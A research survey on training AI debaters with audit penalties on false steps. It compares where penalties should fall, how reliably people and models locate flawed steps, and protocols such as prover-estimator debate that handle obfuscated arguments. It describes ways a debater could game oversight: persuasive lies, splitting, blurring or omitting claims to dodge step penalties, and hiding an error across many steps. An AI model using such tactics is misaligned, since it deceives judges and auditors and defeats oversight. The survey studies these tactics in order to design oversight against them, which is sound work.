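Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without both step labels and an answer checker. They trained a critic model to distinguish good reasoning from bad. The good examples were experts' solutions and any solutions from the model being trained to reason that reached the expert's answer. The bad examples were that model's solutions that reached a different answer, and experts' solutions in which the researchers had planted errors. Because the expert's answer largely serves as an answer key, the method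 is not fully independent of one.

Planting errors could carry over to debate more easily. A developer could take transcripts that passed an audit, change a figure in each, and know where the false step was. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the claims a debater has learned to get past a judge. Training on the critic's scores was also fragile. One model solved 38.4% of a set of school problems when the critic scored every token, compared with 85.8% when the critic scored only the last. Fanconi and colleagues also averaged the scores into one number per solution, so they didn't test whether penalizing particular tokens helps.

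### Three places to put the penalty

Once the auditor has marked the false step, the advantage of each token in A's text can be written as

Aₜ = J − P · mₜ

where J is the advantage from the judge's verdict, P is the audit penalty, and mₜ is 1 for tokens that carry the penalty and 0 for the rest. Setting m to 1 everywhere brings back the penalty on all 900 tokens. To compare the alternatives, suppose again that turn 1 ends with a promise to prove the case with numbers. The promise takes 20 tokens, and the conclusion after the false step in turn 3 takes 100.

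| Tokens that carry the penalty | Number | What training discourages | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false step | 40 | Stating the false base rate | The promise that called for it, and the repetition in turn 5 |
| The false step and everything after it | 440 | Also whatever A says next, sound or not | The promise |
| The false step and the words that led to it | 60 | Also making such promises | The repetition in turn 5 |

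Penalising only the false step protects A's sound sentences best, but it doesn't change how the judge's reward is assigned. Suppose the false figure turns 100 certain defeats into wins. At a 1% audit rate, one of those 100 debates draws the penalty of 100 points, which cancels the gain on the tokens of the false step. The promise in turn 1 shares in all 100 wins and receives no penalty. Training therefore reinforces promises that lead to a winning lie for as long as A keeps telling the lie. A penalty above the break-even point would make the lie rarer and the effect would fade, but until then A would be learning to set up arguments that need false figures.

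The second placement follows Uesato and colleagues' labeling convention. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) also treats every step after an incorrect one as incorrect, though it notes that a later step need not depend on all the earlier ones. *BioPRM* (2026), a checker for laboratory protocols, marks each faulty step separately, so the steps after an early error aren't automatically marked faulty.

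That separate marking suits debate better, because turn 5 might contain independent evidence or a retraction. If A loses 100 points for turn 5 whatever the turn contains, it has no incentive to withdraw the false figure. To discourage repetition, the developer has to penalise turn 5 if it repeats the result but not if it retracts it. The auditor then has to judge the later steps as well, so the label takes more than a little extra work.

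The third placement deals with the promise, but someone has to decide which earlier words led to the lie. An auditor who can look up a base rate still has no way to look up what A would have said without the promise. Replaying the debate from that point would show this, but it would require many more audits. An auditor who guesses will probably blame the decision to calculate, since the false claim was part of a calculation. The penalty would then again discourage a whole style of argument.

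### Crediting the sound part of a failed solution

Nobody has compared these placements in debate training. The closest test comes from mathematics, where Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, used a process reward model only to find the first error in each failed solution. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), gives these rewards:

- 1 at the last token of a correct solution
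- α = 0.5 at the last token of the sound opening of an incorrect solution
- 0 everywhere else

Tokens get credit for rewards that come after them, so every token in the sound opening starts with 0.5 and every token from the error onwards with 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average and skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table gives the resulting advantages for groups of eight in which the rewarded opening makes up a third of each wrong solution:

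| Correct solutions in the group | Tokens of a correct solution | Sound opening of a wrong one | Rest of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −0.58 |

When all eight solutions fail, GRPO gets no training signal, but VPPO still reinforces the sound openings. Once more than about 40% of the group succeeds, the openings get a small negative advantage. Liu and colleagues raised these negative values to zero for the most capable of their three models.

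Failed solutions often contain correct steps worth protecting. In 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step, and on average 34% of the steps came before the first error. Liu and colleagues also restarted a model from these error-free openings on 30 competition problems. The model solved eight problems from at least one opening after failing them in all 32 full attempts. The restarts are weaker evidence than they look, because the model got 32 new attempts from each opening and so had many more chances overall.

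Average scores on eight mathematics tests improved for all three models:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

Dropping the division helps a little by itself, as the middle column shows, which leaves 1.0 to 1.5 points for the credit given to sound openings. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the improvement over GRPO comes from a single competition test. A rival method that combined the step scores into one reward for the whole solution did worse than GRPO on all three models. However, those scores determined 80% of its reward, so it may have done worse more because of the scores than because the reward applied to the whole solution.

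Giving too much credit for a good start lowered the smaller base model's average score. The average was about 35.4 with α between 0.3 and 0.7, but fell to 33.0, below GRPO's, with α = 0.9.

A developer could apply the same principle by exempting everything before the first false claim from the penalty, but there are two reasons to expect a different result. First, the sound opening of a failed solution is often part of a route to the right answer, whereas A's sound opening in the drug debate is part of a case for the wrong one. Extra credit for that opening would reward A for surrounding a lie with true statements. Second, VPPO corrects every failed solution, while a 1% audit corrects about ten debates in 10,000.

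Mistakes in locating the error also have different consequences. The detector that Liu and colleagues used found the labelled first error in 63% of test solutions and placed it too late in only 7%. They consider early flags harmless because, at worst, some sound steps don't receive credit. But if the mark carries a 100-point penalty, an early flag applies that penalty to a sound step.

### Repairing the step instead of penalising it

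A penalty on "80 of every 1,000" makes that figure less likely without indicating the right one, so A may switch to 60 as easily as to 20. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *CausalOPD*, instead used corrections to train a small model to diagnose faults in ventilation systems, diagnose patients, and judge insider-trading cases. A much larger teacher model, which had the correct conclusion and a curated set of rules, checked the small model's reasoning and labeled each step as verified, violated or unresolved.

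When the teacher found a flawed step and had verified every step before it, the method kept those earlier steps and discarded the rest. The small model first learned from repaired continuations that had passed the teacher's checks. It then wrote its own continuations from the same point, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that fixed the error, stayed consistent with the rules and reached the right conclusion.

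After this training, the small model got every step right in 83.2% of cases, compared with 64.4% when Zhang and colleagues applied the same rewards to whole responses. Part of that gap may come from the repaired examples, but the method still reached 77.3% without them. Finding the right step also mattered, since starting the repair at a random step recovered only 41% of the gain.

An audit could supply the correction, because the auditor who rejects 80 has looked up the correct figure, 20. But A's case fails once the step is corrected, so A would have to concede to continue honestly. If A chose its own answer, as Alice does in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the correction should go back further and change that answer. If the developer assigned A its side, training A on the correction works directly against the reward for winning.

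The method also depends on rules that cover nearly every step. In these three fields, the teacher could settle 98% to 99% of steps. Debates on open questions would leave far more steps unresolved. The main version of the method excludes any response with an unresolved step before the error.

### Splitting, blurring and leaving out

Step rewards give a model an incentive to change how it divides its text. In their first version of VPPO, Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the first wrong step, and identified steps by labels such as "Step 1" and "Step 2". A long step that contained sound working followed by an error received no reward, so the model could gain reward by splitting it into short steps and putting the sound working before the wrong one. The number of steps grew rapidly during training. On one algebra problem, the model took 26 steps to reach an answer that a later version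 reached in four.

They stopped this by giving no reward for the end of the sound opening, so extra steps just before the error earned nothing. The number of steps stayed stable and the average score rose from 34.4 to 35.4. The unrewarded part worked best when it was as long as the question. That length has no obvious justification, and they say it may not suit other cases.

An audit penalty could encourage splitting in a similar way. If every token of the false step loses 100 points, a 40-token step is penalized 40 times. A debater can reduce that to five penalties by putting "consider what happens without the drug" in its own sentence and then stating the figure in five tokens. Fixing the total at 100 points per false step removes this advantage but encourages combining false claims, since a debater then loses half as many points for two in one step as for two in separate steps. The developer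 would have to penalize each false claim, however A arranges the sentences.

Blurring is harder to prevent. A could say that heart attacks are "common" in such patients, which leaves the auditor no figure to look up. Lightman and colleagues' neutral label would fit such a step and let the developer decide later whether to treat the step as good or bad. While the model practises its own continuations, CausalOPD counts each verified step as +1, each violated step as −1 and each unresolved step as 0, so a vague step scores less than a definite true one. Under that scoring, stating a figure is better than blurring it whenever the figure is more likely true than false. With a 100-point penalty and one point for a verified claim, A would need to be more than 99% sure, so a penalty that harsh makes vagueness the better choice in nearly every case where a debater has any doubt.

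A could also leave out the base rate, giving the 25% reduction and the bleeding rate and then concluding that the drug prevents more heart attacks than it causes bleeds. The auditor can still mark that conclusion as false, but the premise behind it is missing from the transcript, much as the shortcuts went unmentioned when Google accidentally penalised reasoning. The case is less clear when the conclusion is true but unsupported. *LeanPRM* (2026), which checks the steps of mathematical proofs, marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. LeanPRM's stricter rule gives a debater less reason to hide its premises, but it would also penalise the ordinary omissions any speaker makes under a word limit.

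An opponent offers some protection here that a mathematics checker doesn't. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, the judge found it convincing when Bob pointed to steps that Alice had really skipped. Even so, Alice still relied on shortcuts late in training. No one has tested whether debaters would split, blur or omit claims under a step-level audit penalty.

### Where one step ends

All of these schemes need steps, but speech isn't naturally divided into them. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line. Zhang and colleagues also required separate fields for the stage of the argument, the evidence, the rule applied and the resulting decision. A step with an empty field counted as unresolved. Separate fields make omissions visible, but they suit a diagnosis better than a rebuttal.

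Forcing a format on a model that argues for a judge's approval may do harm. Kenton and colleagues had Alice present solutions as numbered steps of limited length and deducted points for breaking the format, hoping the judge would find small pieces easier to check. Alice's accuracy peaked lower than in the same training without the format, and then the reward hacking became worse. The researchers suspect that following the format took capacity from the mathematics.

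This experiment had no opponent, step labels or audit. It also combined numbering with length limits, so it doesn't show which of the two caused the harm. Numbering can't always be harmful, since the models that Liu and colleagues trained also numbered their steps and still improved. But Alice's situation is closer to a debater's, because she had only a weak judge to persuade, while those models had known answers to learn from.

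The auditor can avoid the problem by marking words after the debate. A would speak freely, and the auditor would underline "80 of every 1,000" in whatever sentence it appeared. A debater's phrasing could still influence where the mark falls, but there would be no numbered format to exploit. Auditors would differ over whether to underline the figure or the whole sentence, but this may matter less than it seems. Once A has written "Without the drug, 80 of every", the next words are almost certain, so a penalty barely affects them. Most of the penalty's effect is on the figure and the few words where A could easily have written something else.

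## How reliably can people and models find the flawed step?

Marking a step as false protects A's sound sentences only if the marked step is the flawed one. Looking up a base rate is easy, but many flaws are harder to locate, and experts often disagree about where they are. The evidence comes from mathematical solutions and records of software agents, so it applies to debate only by analogy.

### Finding the first error in mathematics

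*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to math problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. It tests only whether the first error is found, because it is hard to say whether a later step that does correct algebra on a wrong number is right or wrong. The weakest-link method was also tested on *ProcessBench*.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of *a*, the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the first error, and *b*, the share of sound solutions that it clears:

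F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that never reports an error accepts every sound solution but has *a* = 0, so its F1 is zero. F1 is also zero for a model that reports an error in every solution.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) includes a table comparing how well models find the first error in a solution. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024, has the highest average score across four problem sets, at 87.9, against 75.8 for the paper's own 14-billion-parameter model. On the hardest set, o1-mini found the first error in 74.8% of flawed solutions and recognized 91.7% of sound solutions as correct. The table leaves out the leading models of 2026, so it doesn't show how well they would do.

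Most process reward models judge a step using only what came before it. When Zhang and colleagues also gave their model what came after, the share of cases in which it picked the wrong step as flawed fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. Many of the mistakes it had made without that context involved detours that looked wrong until a later step used them. A debate auditor always has the finished transcript and can also use later steps to judge earlier ones.

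*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a harder test that uses recent competition problems and solutions by leading models. Its human annotation took over 500 hours. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer commercial models on it. The paper's measure, balanced F1, combines the share of wrong steps a model catches and the share of sound steps it accepts in the same way. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Opus 4.6 73.7, Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Three copies of a cheaper open model, which judged separately and then agreed on a joint verdict, beat all but GPT-5.4, at 8% to 16% of what Opus cost.

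Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps, and its score implies that it cleared about 90% of the sound ones. Those rates are tolerable on *Hard2Verify*, where about four in nine steps are wrong. In a debate with one false step among thirty, the same rates would produce nearly five false alarms for every correct detection. If each flagged step were penalized 100 points, most of the penalty would fall on sound steps.

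People also find it harder to locate an error than to confirm that there is none. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level training in mathematics and a reference solution for every problem. On the easiest set, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the sound solutions but only 66.7% of the flawed ones. On the hardest set, they agreed on 80.1% and 47.8%. Agreement would have been lower still if Zheng and colleagues had not first dropped about 30% of the solutions, mainly those on which no three out of five annotators agreed.

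In the hardest set, the annotators also found errors in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer. If debates are similar, an auditor can't skip the ones the right side won.

### Which agent, and when?

*Who&When* is a dataset of 184 failures by 127 teams of software agents. For each failure, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* identifies the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. Three experts took about 84 hours to label the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. A step in this dataset is one agent's whole message or action, so it is closer to a turn in a debate than to a single claim.

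In the original tests, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time with the best method for that task, and the right step 14.2% of the time with the best method for that one. Models have improved a good deal since. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer ones in October 2026, on short transcripts of about 9 steps and long ones of about 29:

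| Model | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages correspond to 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead on long transcripts comes from a single transcript. All five models do better than rules that ignore the content. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the first step is right for 16% of the short transcripts, and always naming the last step is right for 12% of the long ones.

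Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of its written answer. On short transcripts, the probes found the flawed step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the best of three ways of asking the same models found it in 11% to 24%. On long transcripts, the probes found it in 18% to 29% of cases, and asking found it in 4% to 18%. For every model, the probe did better than asking on both sets of transcripts.

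Part of the probes' advantage may come from training on labelled transcripts, which could have taught them what the annotators tended to count as decisive. The models answered without such examples. But the models could evidently use some of the information the probes relied on. When Zheng and colleagues strengthened the link between the parts of a model that attended to the failing step and the parts that wrote its answer, accuracy on short transcripts rose to between 22% and 38%. A developer with access to a model's weights could train a probe on marked audits, though these are slow to collect.

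*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) uses no labels. It scores each action by how much more probable reinforcement learning has made it, using the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. On *Who&When*, the scores located the error almost as well as a method trained for the purpose. In debate, however, reinforcement learning rewards whatever persuades the judge. If the false base rate of 80 has been winning debates, training has made it more probable, and this method would score it as a good step.

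### When the checker takes the blame

The transcripts in *Who&When* contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded both inputs and outputs for 220 failures, in a dataset called *TraceElephant*, and kept the systems so that they could be rerun. With the full records, GPT-4o identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of failures and the flawed step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures were 54% and 17%.

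Rerunning the system added little. The program went back to as many as three suspected steps, steered the agent away from the suspected mistake and monitored the next three steps. This raised step accuracy to 33.3%, which means it found the flawed step in about seven more of the 220 failures. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better on the same records. A debate auditor already has nearly everything the debaters read, apart from any private reasoning.

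Three experts first labelled *TraceElephant* independently. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Krippendorff suggested 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions, so the first-round step labels fell just short. The experts then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed on all of them.

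The flawed step is hard to find partly because of how blame is defined. *TraceElephant* does not count an early mistake as decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it. If that agent misses the mistake, it gets the blame, because the system could still have recovered until then.

In the drug debate, B's job is to attack A's case. Suppose B's reply in turn 4 ignores the base rate. The rule then assigns the failure to turn 4 rather than turn 3, where A made the false claim. This makes sense for an engineer who wants to know which component to repair, but it would be perverse as a rule for the audit penalty, because A would not be penalized for any lie that B missed, and those are the lies that win debates. The rule might even pass the blame from B to the judge, who also had a chance to question the figure, and training doesn't update the judge.

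The definition used for *Who&When* places the failure at A's turn 3 instead. The two datasets would therefore attribute the failure to different debaters in the same debate, and a model trained on *TraceElephant*'s labels could learn not to penalize A.

Telling a model the labeling rule can also greatly raise its measured accuracy. Naagarajan and Streif asked an open model with 24 billion parameters to find the decisive step in failed customer-service runs, most of which failed because the agent gave up. In the labels, the decisive step was the moment of giving up, but the model tended to name an earlier cause. When they told it the rule, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. Debate auditors need similar instructions, including whether to mark repetitions of a false claim and how to treat a claim that was withdrawn.

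### Speaker, turn or step

In every row of the table of newer models, the models named the right agent more often than the right step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. A random guess finds the right agent in 29% of the short transcripts and 12% of the long ones, and the right step in 19% and 4%.

A debate transcript shows who made each claim, so an auditor who finds the false claim also knows which debater made it. The ordinary audit penalty already penalises that debater. Penalising the flawed step also requires identifying the turn, because debater A speaks in turns 1, 3 and 5, and knowing that A was at fault isn't enough to tell which of those turns to penalise.

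Penalizing the whole turn looks like a sensible compromise, since an auditor who marks the wrong step may still have identified the right turn. Near misses seem common. In the original tests on long transcripts, GPT-4o found the exact step only about 4% of the time when it read the whole transcript at once, but came within five steps 43% of the time.

Whether the compromise helps depends on how the blame divides. Suppose A's text in the drug debate consists of ten steps, three in turn 1, four in turn 3 and three in turn 5, and count only the base rate as false. The auditor knows that the transcript contains a false claim and marks the right step half the time. Otherwise the mark falls on one of the other nine steps at random. The table shows how many of the 100 penalty points each step can expect to receive:

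| Where the 100 points go | False step | Each other step in turn 3 | Each step in turns 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all ten steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Evenly over the turn with the mark | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| The marked step only | 50 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

With ten steps, an auditor who is wrong half the time still puts, on average, nine times as much blame on the false step as on any sound one. In general, if the auditor is right with probability *p* and there are *n* steps, the false step receives 100*p* points on average and each sound step receives 100(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1). Marking one step works better than spreading the penalty evenly whenever *p* is greater than 1/*n*, which is 10% here. At 39%, the best result on long agent transcripts, the false step would receive 39 points on average and each sound step about 7.

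The middle row is less attractive than it looked. Spreading the penalty over the turn doesn't protect the steps in turns 1 and 5, because the auditor marks those turns just as often as before. Within turn 3, it shifts some of the penalty from the false step to the three sound ones. This would be true even if all the misses fell inside turn 3. The false step's expected penalty would then be 50 points and each sound step's 16.7 if only the marked step were penalised, compared with 25 points each if the whole turn were. Once the auditor has the right turn, penalising only the marked step is better as long as the auditor picks the false one more than a quarter of the time, which is the rate for guessing among four.

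Penalising the whole turn still has some advantages. An auditor can identify the flawed turn faster than the flawed sentence. The penalty is also less noisy, because a sound step's score varies more if it loses 100 points in one flawed debate out of 18 than if it loses a smaller amount more often. An auditor who is unsure which of two steps is false can also reduce the noise, without changing the expected blame, by dividing the penalty between them in proportion to how likely each is to be false.

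### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

So far the misplaced marks have fallen anywhere. They do much more harm if they tend to fall on one style of argument.

In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 debate transcripts receive a penalty. A calculates in 30% of debates, uses an analogy in the rest, and makes false claims equally often either way. If the penalty falls on the opening step of turn 3, where A chooses between calculation and analogy, it lowers the score for calculating by 70 when A calculated and raises it by 30 when A used an analogy.

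When half of the ten marks are wrong at random, one in nine of the wrong marks lands on the opening step. The resulting pushes on the score for calculating average zero, and their typical size is about 34 per 10,000 debates, compared with about 145 under the ordinary audit penalty. An auditor that is right half the time therefore removes most of the noise from A's choice of style.

Now suppose that when the auditor misses the real error in a flawed debate that contains a calculation, they always mark the step that opened the calculation. The auditor is still right half the time, but the average push on the score for calculating is now −93 per 10,000 debates.

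The difference grows as training continues, because random pushes partly cancel while a constant one accumulates. After 250,000 debates, the random mistakes would typically have moved the score by about 170 in either direction. The habit would have moved it by about −2,300 if A's behaviour had stayed the same, but in practice A would calculate less and less.

Agreement among auditors doesn't rule out a shared habit of blaming one kind of step. Three experts who all blamed the calculation whenever they were unsure would have a high Krippendorff's alpha. Model judges have habits too, such as the preference for early causes in the customer-service runs. In a debate, that preference would put too much blame on opening turns.

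Planted errors could supply training labels, and they can also show whether an auditor's mistakes fall mostly on one kind of step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) tests error finders on medical reasoning, using 225 original arguments and 225 copies that each contain a planted error. A developer could plant equal numbers of errors in calculations and in analogies, mix these transcripts with untouched ones, and count how often auditors wrongly mark a sound step of each kind. An auditor with 60% accuracy and the same error rate on both kinds may be safer to train on than one with 80% accuracy whose mistakes all fall on calculations.

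## What if no single step can be blamed?

An auditor can find the false base rate in the drug debate by looking it up. In other failed arguments, the auditor can't single out one step, either because nobody can tell where the error is or because several steps are jointly at fault. It is then unclear which step to penalize, and a penalty on the whole transcript becomes easier to defend.

### Debates about floating ice

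In late 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of models. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the test. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both debaters understood the physics, but the judge didn't. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

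Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers therefore made each debater support a claim with two to four smaller claims. The opponent raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one objection, so the judge eventually had to settle one narrow point.

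This works only if the honest debater knows where to object. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They assert this claim and that it implies their answer, then defend each assertion by the same method.

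A debater can hide an error by splitting a false conclusion into several assertions. Let F be the false conclusion and M a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts "M" and "if M, then F". If M is true, only the second assertion is false. If M is false, only the first is false, because formal logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. Each assertion therefore has a 50% chance of being the false one. Splitting both again gives four assertions, each with a 25% chance of being the false one, and the debater can keep splitting indefinitely.

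The honest experts knew that the conclusion was wrong, but often for reasons unrelated to their opponent's steps. A physicist who recognises the right answer from experience with similar problems may still be unable to say which of thirty unfamiliar claims about forces is mistaken. In Barnes and Christiano's published examples, reading every claim seemed to be the only way to find the flaw. They give no success rate, and when a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the reply was "Not systematically".

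An honest argument can look much like a flawed one in which no single step can be blamed. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

### One error in fifty steps

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has made public. Suppose debater A claims that it is prime and, to support this, divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into 50 intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. The auditor can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, so exactly one of the 50 claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one could keep dividing that interval until they had the factor,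 and there is no known efficient method for finding it. The auditor therefore knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong.

If the factor is equally likely to be in any interval, each step has a 2% chance of being the false one. Dividing the 100-point penalty in proportion gives each step 2 points. The weakest-link method couldn't do better, since the verdict gives no reason to think one interval is more likely than another to contain the factor.

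But dividing the penalty weakens it. Suppose the argument turns certain defeat into certain victory and the auditor checks 1% of debates. If the words of each step receive only that step's share, their expected penalty is 0.02 points, while their reward from the win is a full point. Training would strongly reinforce the argument. Stretching it to 100 steps would halve each share.

The shares deter A only if their sum applies to the step where A decides to make the argument. If training assigns each step its own share of the penalty plus all later shares, the first step receives 100 points, the 25th receives 52 and the last receives 2. A whole-transcript penalty gives every step 100. Either way, the first step receives the full penalty and the argument only breaks even.

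When the 50 steps are ordinary factual claims, an auditor can check them all. But an auditor who misjudges 1% of steps would fail about 40% of 50-step arguments that contain no errors.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest opponent doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true.

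1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A program draws true-or-false values from those probabilities and uses an agreed rule to work out whether the claim would then hold. The result scores the estimator's earlier figure.
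5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the draw.

With k rounds still to come, the prover's reward for a round is

rₖ = ρ⁻ᵏ · s · (z − p)

where p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, z is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if not, and s is 1 if the prover said the estimate was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The number ρ is at least 1 and sets how much more the later rounds count. The prover also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how far the estimator's first figure agrees with its answer. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.

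In the RSA-2048 debate, the estimator can determine that the number isn't prime but can't locate the factor. Exactly one of the 50 interval claims is false, so the estimator gives each a probability of 98%, and it gives "the number is prime" a probability of 0. Suppose the prover picks an interval and says that 98% is too low, and a judge can check the interval directly. The prover gains 0.02 points 98% of the time and loses 0.98 points 2% of the time, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing on average from an error that it can't locate either.

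Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and support its answers with sufficiently stable arguments, its best strategy is to answer nearly all questions correctly. This holds on average over many questions, against an estimator that responds as well as it can to whatever the prover does. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and in their bound the amount grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. A prover with 50 steps to present would therefore normally have to spread them over several rounds.

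An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρε whenever each subclaim's is at most ε. Suppose two thirds of studies find a drug effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the claim that most studies find it effective, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all of its 50 steps, it can be wrong every time even though each step is wrong only 2% of the time, so ρ = 50.

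The rewards are only partly tied to single claims. Each round scores one claim, but the score measures the estimator's error, not whether the prover lied. The guarantee applies to the total over all rounds, and the protocol doesn't specify which of the prover's words each round's reward should go to. An obfuscated argument fails as a whole, with no penalty for any particular step.

The result is a theorem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training experiments to future work. They have since corrected an error in the proof's definition of stability. They assume that the two debaters know the same things. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the work, Irving accepts that a stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

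### Must a sound argument be stable?

In the same discussion, Barnes objects that the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as proofs that need every step. Some knowledge may have no short, stable argument behind it. A model that has learned to translate by finding patterns in text might know that a translation is right without being able to justify it step by step, so it could lose even as an honest prover.

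The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this is the safer way to fail, and they think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. For mathematical claims, they suggest that debaters could supply proofs for a computer to check. In other fields, a prover can make an argument more stable by adding independent evidence, but the judge then has to know that the evidence is independent, since three studies that reuse the same flawed data count as one.

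Barnes accepts that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The corrected definition also answers part of the objection. A chain of three necessary steps has ρ = 3, which makes it slightly more stable than the majority of studies, so the condition excludes long chains more than short ones. Nobody yet knows how often the important questions have stable arguments, and Irving agrees that finding out will take experiments with people.

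*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the condition a rule of the game. If the opponent shows that an argument is too sensitive to single errors, the debater who made it loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the original answer is false, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of moving to a false subclaim.

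Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim when most of them don't. At least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so a random check has about a one-in-four chance of finding one. If the debater claims only 50 of 99, there may be only one misreported study, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

The difference grows over several rounds. If each of three rounds has 66 favourable studies out of 99, the debate rests on about 970,000 elementary claims, yet an opponent could expect to catch a lie after about 60 debates. If each round instead has a 50-step chain, the debate rests on only 125,000 claims, but catching a lie could take 125,000 debates. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the human judge only to answer questions. On this account, a debater who offers a long chain of uncertain steps should lose because of the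 argument's structure, whichever step is wrong.

### When two steps share the fault

Sometimes an auditor understands what went wrong but still can't blame a single step. Over five years, the drug prevents 5 heart attacks and causes 8 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients. If both rates are constant, A could say that the drug prevents 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patients over ten years and causes about 2 serious bleeds per 1,000 over one year. Both figures are correct, but a judge who compares them directly will think the drug does more good than harm. Suppose the auditor penalises misleading arguments as well as false claims, and deducts 100 points.

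One way to divide the blame is to remove each step in turn and see whether the penalty would disappear. The misleading comparison needs both figures, so this test assigns each step the full 100 points, 200 in all. But if A uses the false base rate and also invents a trial in which the drug saved lives, either lie alone is enough to mislead the judge. Removing just one leaves the penalty in place, so the test assigns zero to both.

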